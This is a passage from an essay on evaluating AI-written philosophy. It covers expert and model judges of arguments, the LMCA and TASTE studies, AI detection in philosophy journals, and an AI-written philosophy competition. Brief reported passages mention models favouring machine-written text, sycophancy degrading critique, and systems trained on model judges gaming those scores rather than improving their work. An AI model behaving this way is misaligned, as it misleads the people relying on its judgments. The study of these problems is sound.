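Strohmaier makes a similar complaint about a computer science paper he reviewed. He says it was obviously AI-written, with endless sentences strung together with semicolons and dashes that inflated trivial details, while important information was in one of many appendices. This seems inconsistent with GPT-4.5's 4.6 for clarity. The difference is probably due to length, since a writer has fewer chances to lose all sense of proportion in a short answer to a set question than in a full paper. Style may therefore help AI in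 short answers but hurt it in long ones, so it is risky to infer from the existing ratings how philosophers would judge AI-written papers.

Researchers could take style out of the comparison by having one editor rewrite every answer, or by showing judges only a numbered list of each answer's premises and inferences. Nobody in these studies appears to have tried either method with philosophy. The list would be a good way to compare arguments, but it would also remove some of an answer's merits, since philosophers count clear writing as part of what makes a paper good.

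### When judges suspect a machine

Cooper and colleagues found that judges still guess who wrote a text when the author's name is withheld. Reviewers in other fields also guess, often correctly. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers read research proposals by people and by AI systems. They correctly identified 79 percent of the AI-written proposals and 72 percent of the human ones.

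Judges who guess this accurately could distort a blind rating. If they took half a point off any text they believed a machine wrote, then at the physicists' rates AI-written texts would lose about 0.40 points on average (0.79 × 0.5) and human texts 0.14 (0.28 × 0.5), so the study would understate the AI texts' relative quality by about a quarter of a point. The half-point penalty is made up, but judges who dislike machine writing would err in this direction. Participants in the Meng study were sceptical of AI and had chosen questions they expected to expose it. If they did penalise answers they suspected, the model's lead in 2025 should have been larger than 0.44 without that penalty. Length or fluency therefore explains the model's success much better than suspicion does.

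A simple precaution is to ask judges to guess whether AI wrote each text, as well as to score it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five university admissions officers rated 100 essays for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written. Applicants wrote half of the essays and AI wrote the other half, and the researchers matched the two sets so that the applicants who submitted them had similar backgrounds. Most of the officers could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, though one gave nearly every essay the same likelihood rating.

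With both ratings, a researcher can check whether human essays that judges mistook for AI score lower than other human essays. If they do, judges may be marking them down because they suspect AI, or the essays may be dull and generic, which would make them look like AI and also deserve a low score. To separate these explanations, a researcher can give the same essay to two groups of judges, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. Any consistent difference in scores must then come from the label, because the text is identical.

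Outside experiments, philosophers mostly encounter AI-written work as referees and editors who suspect it but cannot be sure. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote that such papers often contain an interesting idea that he would like to see someone write a good paper about. He added that about half of them seem to argue that built-in limitations prevent AI from knowing things. Daniel Greco, who had seen suspected AI papers as both a referee and an editor, commented on Daily Nous that he had never thought one was good and wondered what to do about it.

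Referees' experience is informative about the AI-written papers they notice, but much less so about the rest, because they don't recognize a good paper as AI-written if it doesn't read like AI. Blind ratings avoid this problem by including every text, whether or not anyone suspects that AI wrote it.

Judges may have a fair reason to mark a text down because a machine wrote it. One philosopher whom Ye and colleagues interviewed gave published texts more trust and charity because their authors had usually given the problem a lot of time and thought. Schwitzgebel similarly argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that he has better reason to take an article seriously if he knows that a respected colleague worked to find the right words than if the colleague merely approved what a model had written.

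Considering the source is sensible when a reader has to decide what to read, or whether to spend an hour on an obscure passage that may be profound or empty. There is less reason to do so once a judge has worked through the argument. If an essay attacks the second premise of the zombie argument with a clear counterexample, the counterexample works or fails regardless of who thought of it. Most judging falls between these cases, since few referees check every citation or follow every implication, and it is reasonable for them to consider the source for the parts they take on trust.

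In *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, Weinberg (2026) lists efforts to test and measure what AI can do in philosophy, including a writing contest and a study of AI's philosophical skills, both covered by Daily Nous in September 2026. Easwaran, Greco and the other judges of the *AI Philosophy Competition* know that every essay is mainly AI-generated, so even without the usual blinding, suspicion of AI authorship can't favour one entry over another. The results are due at the end of January, but because there are no human essays in the pool, they will not show how the winners compare with what philosophers write themselves.

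## How far expert judges agree with one another, and model judges with them

In 2025, a group of philosophers and students rated GPT-4.5's answers above the professors'. The published scores were averages, so we can't tell from them how closely the raters agreed about which answers were good. If they hardly agreed, a different group might well have preferred the professors' answers.

Two experts who grade the same competition proof agree on the verdict about nine times in ten. Comparable figures for philosophy are rare, and the most detailed come from the dataset of arguments that Cooper and colleagues collected and rated.

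### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet people on both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. They also expect judging to be easier when an argument responds to a particular text, and when the judge answers several narrow questions as well as one broad one.

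Each item in the dataset pairs a position (a passage defending some claim) with a critique of it. The topics include ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. There are 951 critiques of 442 positions, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, but Emery Cooper supplied 946 of them, so the dataset largely records one expert's judgment. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

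The raters used seven scales, each running from 0 to 1:

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing |
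| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The rating guide gives some of these numbers a fairly exact meaning. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75 percent likely. Refuting X alone lowers the probability of Z by a third, to 50 percent, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives about 0.17, roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes. To set the overall score, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors.

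### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is about the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish a moral conclusion. The position claims to have done it, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
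3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look factual, since one reports what somebody believes and the other how reliable she is.

One critique objects that the first premise contains an "ought". All three raters gave it 1 for centrality, because the argument would collapse if the objection were right. Their scores were 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, and 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The objection fails because the first premise only reports a belief. Someone who thinks that Bertie owes Madeline nothing, or that there are no moral duties at all, can still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise.

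Another critique attacks the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to mean, among other things, that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do, which is a moral claim. All three raters gave this critique 1 for strength, and their overall scores were 0.95, 1 and 1.

The two critiques open in almost the same words, so a judge can't tell them apart by style. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It identified the first premise as describing a belief but still judged that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Its written assessment gives a reason for every score, so a reader who did not go back to the argument might well trust it. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest errors, and consider it typical in how little the model reasoned before reaching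 its verdict. Models reasoned more thoroughly when their instructions included worked examples, which prevented some of these mistakes.

The raters agreed about the successful critique, but other philosophers might not share their view. Mark Nelson, for example, published the Aunt Dahlia argument in 1995 as a counterexample to the gap between "is" and "ought", so he would presumably have scored the critique much lower.

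### Before and after discussion

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two others rate some of them. The raters first worked separately, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the arguments, not just because others disagreed.

The distance between two sets of ratings is roughly their average difference on the 0-to-1 scales, with half the weight on the overall score. Before the discussion, each person's ratings were between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average. Afterwards they were 0.06 to 0.07 away. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because each person's own ratings are part of the average and GPT-5's are not. But GPT-5 was also further away in a comparison without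 that problem. On 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.21.

Most large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique, and discussion usually reduced them to 0.3 or less. Even raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was right came to agree on its strength, which is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset.

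Three disagreements remained large. One was about a critique of the claim that only interference by others can make people less free, so lack of money does not. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both face the same constraint, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

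Another case involved a proposal to relocate households until every district matches the country's ethnic mix. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters could not agree on how far the proposal had already taken this obvious objection into account. In the third case, they found each other's interpretations of the text implausible.

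These disagreements resemble the one between the two imagined referees of the essay on zombies, who both see the missing reply but weigh it differently. Only three of 52 critiques caused such disagreement, but the proportion could easily be higher in a philosophy journal, because the raters were collaborators on a project and had tried to avoid very unclear positions. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have disagreed more about intuitions.

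Critiques by language models were often hard to rate. A model sometimes made a correct point, apparently by accident, then added an explanation that showed it had not understood the point. Some raters gave credit for the point, while others withheld it because of the explanation. Referees face the same choice when they find an interesting idea in a paper they suspect is AI-written.

### Models as judges of the same arguments

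Cooper and colleagues also tested how well models rank critiques of the same position. Putting two critiques in the wrong order costs a model the difference between their human scores. Confusing a critique rated 0.45 with one rated 0.43 costs only 0.02, while reversing the two about Aunt Dahlia costs nearly a full point. These are some of the average losses for models available in 2025:

| Judge | Average loss |
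|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

More capable models generally did better. This was not guaranteed, since training a model to please its users, for example, could have made it a worse critic. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small enough to be noise. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that it does not carry over to this task.

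The losses may also make the models look better than they are. In this dataset the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are nearly always strong. A model could therefore get many comparisons right by recognising who wrote each critique.

Newer models have improved. By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings contain some noise, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine LMCA with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. They estimate the ceiling on the combined index at 91, and Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score,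 73.6. The best models were also well below the ceiling on LMCA alone, but at the current pace they would start to approach it in about a year.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Referees have to judge whether an objection works and also whether a piece of work is worth anyone's time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the second kind of judgment with proposals for AI safety research, which, like philosophy, has no answer key.

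Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then split into two pairs to discuss their differences and revise their scores. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

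Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement was 49 percent. Agreement rose to 68 percent only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence.

This need not conflict with the success of discussion among Cooper's raters, because the two studies measured different things. Cooper's raters all talked to one another and then compared their ratings within the group. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people who had not been in the same conversation. Talking can make two people agree more with each other without making either of them agree more with anyone else. Any panel that confers before announcing a verdict, such as the editors of a journal, could have this problem.

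For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. Agreement on the full set of proposals was much lower.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best among the models, at 60 percent. It was also the only one that improved consistently with more reasoning, having scored 48 percent at its lowest setting. The others all scored within the range that guessing could produce, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and even Opus 5, which had the highest score on the conceptual reasoning index. With only 92 pairs, coin tosses would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the test is too small to rank the models. But the results show no sign of the steady progress seen on LMCA.

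Part of the difficulty is that models apply a different standard. Both the researchers and the models were told not to worry much about how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure is comparable with its overall 60 percent, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A judge that does that much worse than chance probably has a consistent preference that the experts don't share.

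### Marking student essays

Universities have far more data on judging prose than philosophy journals do. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test of three models from early 2026 on 761 psychology essays that British students had submitted for their degrees. The models put an essay in the same grade band as the human examiners 63 percent of the time at Cambridge, 53 percent at Nottingham and 35 percent at Manchester Metropolitan.

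The differences between universities probably reflect the spread of grades more than the models' skill. If 60 percent of a university's essays receive an upper second, a judge who gives every essay an upper second will be right 60 percent of the time. Cambridge had the narrowest range of grades and Manchester Metropolitan the widest.

The models' marks were closer to the middle of the scale than the examiners' marks. A model typically gave several points less to an essay that examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to one they had marked at 50. Some of this would happen with a second human marker too, because an unusually high mark is often partly the result of a generous examiner. But the models also gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which the examiners did not reward in the same way. A judge with these habits could badly misjudge philosophy.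 Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief is three pages long and plainly written, and it is one of the most influential philosophy papers of the twentieth century.

The models gave an essay the same or nearly the same mark each time they marked it, and their marks were much closer to one another's than to the examiners'. Someone who saw only the models' marks might have taken this agreement as a sign of accuracy.

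Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested whether models rank several kinds of physics work in the same order of quality as human markers do. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. On 771 university exam questions, five models reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 without seeing the official solutions. They reached 0.72 to 0.85 on school and textbook questions, and more than 0.83 on graphs produced by students or AI systems.

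The models marked answers to the school and textbook questions more accurately when given an official solution. A deliberately wrong solution made their marks much less accurate, because they marked down correct answers that differed from it. So the models were partly relying on the solution instead of working out the physics. A marking guide that takes one side in a philosophical dispute might have a similar effect.

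The results for the essays were very different. The essays were about 300 words each, on topics such as Karl Popper's and Thomas Kuhn's rival accounts of science, which makes them closer to philosophy than anything else in the study. Each student or AI system had written a set of five. The models' first marks averaged 52, while the human average was 66. When the researchers showed the models sample essays with human marks, the models' average rose to 64 and their typical error fell to between three and six points. But the correlation with the human ranking was still close to zero, so the models had learned the usual level of human marks without learning which essays deserved higher ones.

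It is unclear whether anyone could have done better. The five human markers all had experience with the course, yet the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05. Averaging their marks cancels some of the noise, but with agreement this low, even a perfect judge of whatever quality the markers were all responding to would correlate with their average at only about 0.5. The essays may have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank. The study is therefore strong evidence that matching the usual marks proves little, but only weak evidence that models judge essays worse than people do.

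### How steady philosophers' judgments are

Philosophers might be expected to judge philosophical questions more consistently than physicists do, since that is their job. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), using pairs of moral puzzles. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can save them by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, by pushing a man into its path. Most people find pushing worse, but participants who read about pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions alike.

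The order in which moral puzzles were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as strongly as those of other academics and the general public. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue.

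These experiments tested brief verdicts on imaginary cases, and someone who spends a day on a paper may be less easily swayed. But blind ratings of short answers are fairly similar to those verdicts. Cooper's raters normally saw the critiques of a position one after another, so a strong critique may have made the next one look worse. Order also affected some models in TASTE, where swapping two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A researcher can run a model on both orders and average the results, as Baig and colleagues did, but a person will remember the proposals from the first reading.

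The 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of nearly 1,800 philosophers, shows that philosophers are far from agreeing on conclusions. 52 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32 percent rejected it or leaned against it. Two philosophers picked at random from those who took a side would agree about 53 percent of the time. On philosophical zombies, 16 percent thought them inconceivable, 37 percent conceivable but impossible, and 24 percent possible. If philosophers graded essays on zombies by whether they shared the conclusion, most of them would give almost any essay a bad grade.

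Choosing more specialised judges does not necessarily help. About a fifth of all respondents favoured theism, but a clear majority of specialists in the philosophy of religion did. The specialists may know better arguments, or religious people may be more likely to take up the subject. A panel of these specialists would be well qualified to assess an essay on Gödel's argument, but might reach a verdict that most other philosophers would reject.

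Agreement among journal referees matters most for careers in philosophy, but philosophy journals don't seem to have published much data on it. In other fields, referees agree little. In 2010, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel combined 48 studies of journal refereeing and found an average kappa of 0.17. The figure was about 0.80 for the judges of competition proofs and 0.22 for the two referees in the worked example near the start.

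*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, committees choosing at random would have rejected about 75 percent of them. The committees clearly agreed more than chance would predict, but many acceptances depended on which committee reviewed the paper.

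Some of this disagreement is useful. Editors often choose referees for their different expertise, and one who knows the history of a problem will notice things that a logician will miss. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists examine 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two human reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism only about 3 percent of the time. Reviewers who raise different objections can all be right, and the author learns more from them than from reviewers who all raise the same ones.

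### Mistakes that judges share

Judges who share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose each of three judges is right about 80 percent of essays. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree 68 percent of the time, and a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

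Model judges seem to repeat one another more than human judges do. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism 21 percent of the time, about seven times as often as two human reviewers did. On a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, significant and backed by evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60 percent and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48 percent. This comparison may favour the model, because it could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the people made nearly nine on average, including some minor ones. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. One AI referee could therefore add a good deal to a panel, but a second would add much less.

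*TIGER* (2026) found a similar pattern in preferences between research ideas. The researchers trained programs to predict which of two ideas a particular judge would rate higher. The judges were three language models and two people who had or were working towards doctorates. A program trained on one model's ratings predicted another model's preferences 76 to 91 percent of the time, but the two people's only 46 to 67 percent. A program trained on either person's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75 percent of the time. The models' preferences were clearly more like one another's than like the two people's, though two people are too few to represent researchers in general.

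Models also share a taste for writing by models. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between two versions of a text, such as the abstract of a scientific paper, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to choose the machine-written version, and did so more often than human judges. The size of the effect may be different for newer models and for essays. But this shared taste adds to the risk, already present with proofs, that a system trained on model judges' scores will improve those scores more than its work.

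Human judges share mistakes too, and a test that scores models by their agreement with people can't reveal those mistakes. If a model noticed a real flaw that all of Cooper's raters had missed in a critique, it would lose points for saying so. This matters little while models make mistakes as plain as Opus 4's about Aunt Dahlia. As models approach the ceiling on LMCA, it will become harder to tell whether they judge worse or better than the experts.

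A partial solution is to write test cases whose answers are known in advance. Ospanov and colleagues did this for mathematics by planting errors in correct proofs. In philosophy, someone could take a good essay and change one step so that the conclusion no longer follows, without changing the style or length. Judges who gave both versions the same mark would have missed the error, however well they agreed with one another. This would work for faulty inferences and misreadings of an opponent, but not for a disputed premise such as the conceivability of zombies, because the test writer would first have to decide who is right.

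## AI-written philosophy in journals and competitions

Journal editors and referees usually have to guess which texts a model wrote, while researchers who run experiments know. Evidence from journals is therefore messier, but it shows what people do with AI when a publication is at stake.

### How much published philosophy contains AI text

Max Noichl, of Utrecht University, kept feeling that the philosophy he was reading had "a distinct AI smell", so he tried to measure how much of it was AI-generated. For *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026), he ran 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021 through a program that estimates whether a model produced a text. About 12 percent of the text from 2026 scored as AI-generated.

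The detector, MELD, is a language model that its developers trained on texts they knew to be by people or by AI. It gives every token in a new text a score, and the user decides how high a score must be to count as AI. Noichl set this threshold with papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which must be human work because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. He accepted that MELD could wrongly flag 1 percent of this older material. In its developers' own tests, MELD catches 99.7 percent of AI texts at that false-positive rate.

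Errors at these rates make little difference to the total. If p is the true share of AI text, MELD should flag a share of 0.997p + 0.01(1 − p). Setting that equal to 0.12 gives a p of about 11 percent. Noichl suspects that MELD does less well on text from the newest models. If it caught only 80 percent of AI text, the true share would be about 14 percent.

It is less clear what the 12 percent consists of, because Noichl counted any text that a model had written or edited. A sentence that a philosopher wrote and a model polished counts as much as one the model composed. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) describes the figure as the share of published philosophy that involves "some AI assistance". The share of text can also differ greatly from the share of papers. In figures for top law reviews that Leiter Reports (2026) published in September,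 AI seemed to have written only about 1 percent of the words in 2026 articles, but 25 articles contained some AI text. Nine of those contained more than 5 percent, and one contained about 65 percent.

Noichl's sample isn't representative of philosophy. At most 568 of the papers came directly from the two journals he searched, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*. The rest came from archives where authors post their own work, and philosophers who do this may use AI more or less than others.

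We can't infer from the estimate whether AI text makes papers better or worse. Finding out would require philosophers to rate flagged and unflagged papers from the same journals without knowing which were which.

A detector accurate enough to measure a trend may still make too many errors to justify accusing an author. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a journal screening 1,000 human-written submissions a year would wrongly accuse about ten people. The commercial detector Pangram reports one false positive in 10,000, which would mean one wrong accusation in ten years. But Noichl warns that it is still hard to distinguish editing or translation from full generation, and an author who used a model only to translate may have broken no rule. In July, Daily Nous advised referees not to use detectors at all, partly because of doubts about their accuracy and partly because uploading a manuscript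 may breach confidentiality.

### An article that a journal published on purpose

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, submitted the article and supplied its thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he says he treated Claude much as a "heavy-handed supervisor" in some fields treats a doctoral student on a joint paper. He focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest. The journal lists Goldstein as the only author, and the article mentions Claude in the acknowledgments at the end.

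The case shows that a professional philosopher working with a 2026 model can produce an article that a leading journal will publish. It is much weaker evidence of what Claude could have done alone, because Goldstein chose what to argue and caught mistakes. The editors also had a reason to publish the article that was unrelated to its quality. Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking* that they wanted to start a debate about the nature of scholarship and academic articles, and that the editor in chief, Jason Brennan, called the publication an experiment.

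Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal banned AI-authored content within two weeks of Goldstein's account. The journal explains in its new policy that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. Under this policy, the editors could reject an AI-written paper they thought excellent, because a hiring committee would learn little from its publication about what the author can do. The policy therefore doesn't imply that Goldstein's article was bad.

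Other journals rely on disclosure. *Ethics* requires authors who submit AI-generated text or images to disclose which tools they used and how, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. Such rules may have little effect. A commenter on Daily Nous cited research by He and Bu in which only 76 of about 75,000 papers, from many fields, disclosed any use of AI. This may be partly because scholars who are open about working with AI face problems for it. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers' debates about AI have neglected these problems.

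### Floods of submissions and AI-written referee reports

Editors say most of the AI-written papers they notice are far worse than anything a good journal would publish. Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, reported a double-digit number of submissions with strong signs of machine-generated content. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes him as saying that nothing in them made much sense and that the authors frequently gave false university affiliations. He suspected someone was testing the journal's detection systems.

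Schuklenk wrote because his journal had published a critique of an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The article, about a sports event that permits doping, cited works that did not exist, and that journal retracted it. An editor can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but needs much longer to show that a fluent argument establishes nothing.

*AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (Chronicle of Higher Education, 2026) describes editors in applied linguistics and writing studies whose submissions have doubled or tripled in a year, and authors who complete a full set of revisions in one evening. Philosophy is probably just as exposed. Gibson (2026), in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, says that part of the subject's appeal is that it needs no special equipment or rare materials, but this also means that anyone with a chatbot can produce something that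 looks like a submission.

By July 2026 Kenny Easwaran had suspected AI in about a dozen of the papers he handled as an editor. He thought only one promising enough to send to a referee. He recognised another as AI-written only after the referee had written comments, and apologised. The papers introduced formalism they never used, or promised arguments they never gave. Easwaran did not believe that anything AI had really authored was getting past editors' first check. Noichl's estimate is consistent with this, because many of the papers he flagged could be a person's work with some sentences written by a model.

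Editors and referees don't always agree about which papers are AI-written. An associate professor told Daily Nous that 20 minutes with a manuscript had left them completely convinced it was AI-written. The editor was less sure, so the professor still had to write comments for the author.

Some referees may be using AI too. In April 2026, Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* described a PhD student whose paper was rejected after one detailed, encouraging report and one that recommended rejection. Months later someone remarked that the encouraging report sounded like AI, and several detectors flagged it. The student pointed out that nobody needs to wait months for a journal to get feedback from a model. The philosopher Daniel Weltman commented that he was 95 percent sure he had once received an AI-written report.

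Two cases are little evidence, but reviewers elsewhere commonly use AI. More than a third of the reviewers who answered a survey by IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, admitted using generative AI to write or improve their reports, often against the publisher's rules. Rules vary between publishers. Springer Nature's policy, which Daily Nous quotes, is that the key question is "not whether AI is used, but how it is used". Elsevier forbids referees to upload even their own reports to AI tools for polishing, while Taylor & Francis allows referees to use AI to improve their language.

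One commenter defended AI refereeing by arguing that referees ought to use the most reliable means of finding errors that the journal permits, which sometimes means using AI. Brian Weatherson replied that a rule can be right even if breaking it would sometimes be better. A safe driver may occasionally have good reason to speed, but we still want speed limits. Similarly, AI might improve some reports, but allowing it could lower the average quality if too many referees went from using it to double-check their work to having it do the work.

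The help may also be of limited use. Another commenter gave Claude Opus 4.6 a draft that ignored a major literature. The model missed the omission, raised some trivial worries and recommended publication with minor revisions. Newer models would probably do better, but AI-written reports also overlap far more than human ones, so two of them give an editor much less than two independent opinions.

Editors will discuss this at a conference at New York University in April 2027. Weinberg lists the editors in chief of nine philosophy journals among the confirmed participants. The organisers hope for a coordinated response. Easwaran doubts that philosophers could or should coordinate, and would prefer different groups to try different policies.

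### The AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, of the National University of Singapore, have invited people to submit AI-written philosophy openly. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, they want to find out how good AI is at philosophy, using methods that other philosophers can inspect.

Goodsell and Thornley let each entrant submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could give some guidance. Entrants also had to explain in a methodology report how they produced each essay. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods.

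Besides Easwaran and Daniel Greco, the judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Herman Cappelen. The announcement does not set out a marking scheme. These philosophers work on very different subjects, so unless they agree on criteria, they may disagree about whether a bold idea with gaps in its defence should beat a modest idea without gaps.

First prize will show that the judges preferred one AI-generated essay to the others, but all of them could still be poor. It would be more informative if several judges said they would recommend the winner to a good journal. Even then, they would know the essay was AI-generated. Some might be generous because they were impressed that a program wrote it at all, while others might be harsher than they would be with a colleague.

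First Proof's pool consisted entirely of AI solutions, which was not a problem because each solution is correct or incorrect regardless of the others. The organisers of a future philosophy competition could mix AI-generated essays with unpublished essays by professional philosophers and keep the sources secret. If an AI-generated essay won, it would at least have beaten human work.

A win will also be better evidence of what people can get out of AI than of what AI typically writes. Suppose a system writes an essay of prize-winning quality once in 100 attempts. An entrant who generates 200 essays with it has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one that good (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The entrant still has to recognise it, which may take a good philosopher. The methodology reports should help if they state how many drafts the entrant discarded and who chose the one to submit. They should also show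 how much guidance each system received. An entrant who worked as Goldstein did with Claude, supplying the thesis and some of the arguments, could argue that AI had generated most of the essay.

AI agents can enter the competition, but only with a human "custodian" who gives a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026) presents a message from an agent called Clips, running on a DeepSeek model, which reported that it had written an essay of about 2,300 words but couldn't find a custodian. It wrote that the results would therefore show only "what an AI does when a human vouches". Weinberg wondered whether someone was playing a joke on him. Either way, the complaint overstates the rule, because the custodian only has to handle the submission and correspondence, not vouch for the essay. But the rule may keep out some entries that no human selected, which would have been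 the best evidence of what AI does by itself.

### Whether an excellent paper deserves publication whoever wrote it

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should strongly consider an AI-written paper if it is excellent, by which they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. Their main premise is that journals exist to spread excellent philosophy. To support it, they imagine Bob, who wakes in the night to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. The referees and editors accept the paper before reading his cover letter, which explains how he wrote it. They think most people would say the journal should still publish it.

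Eva and colleagues anticipate the reason that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* later gave for its ban. If Bob is a terrible philosopher while awake, his publications will mislead hiring committees. They reply that this is the committees' problem, since editors judging a brilliant undergraduate's paper don't consider whether she will become a philosopher or whether publication would make her career. They also say that people would still want something like journals in a utopia where nobody needed a job.

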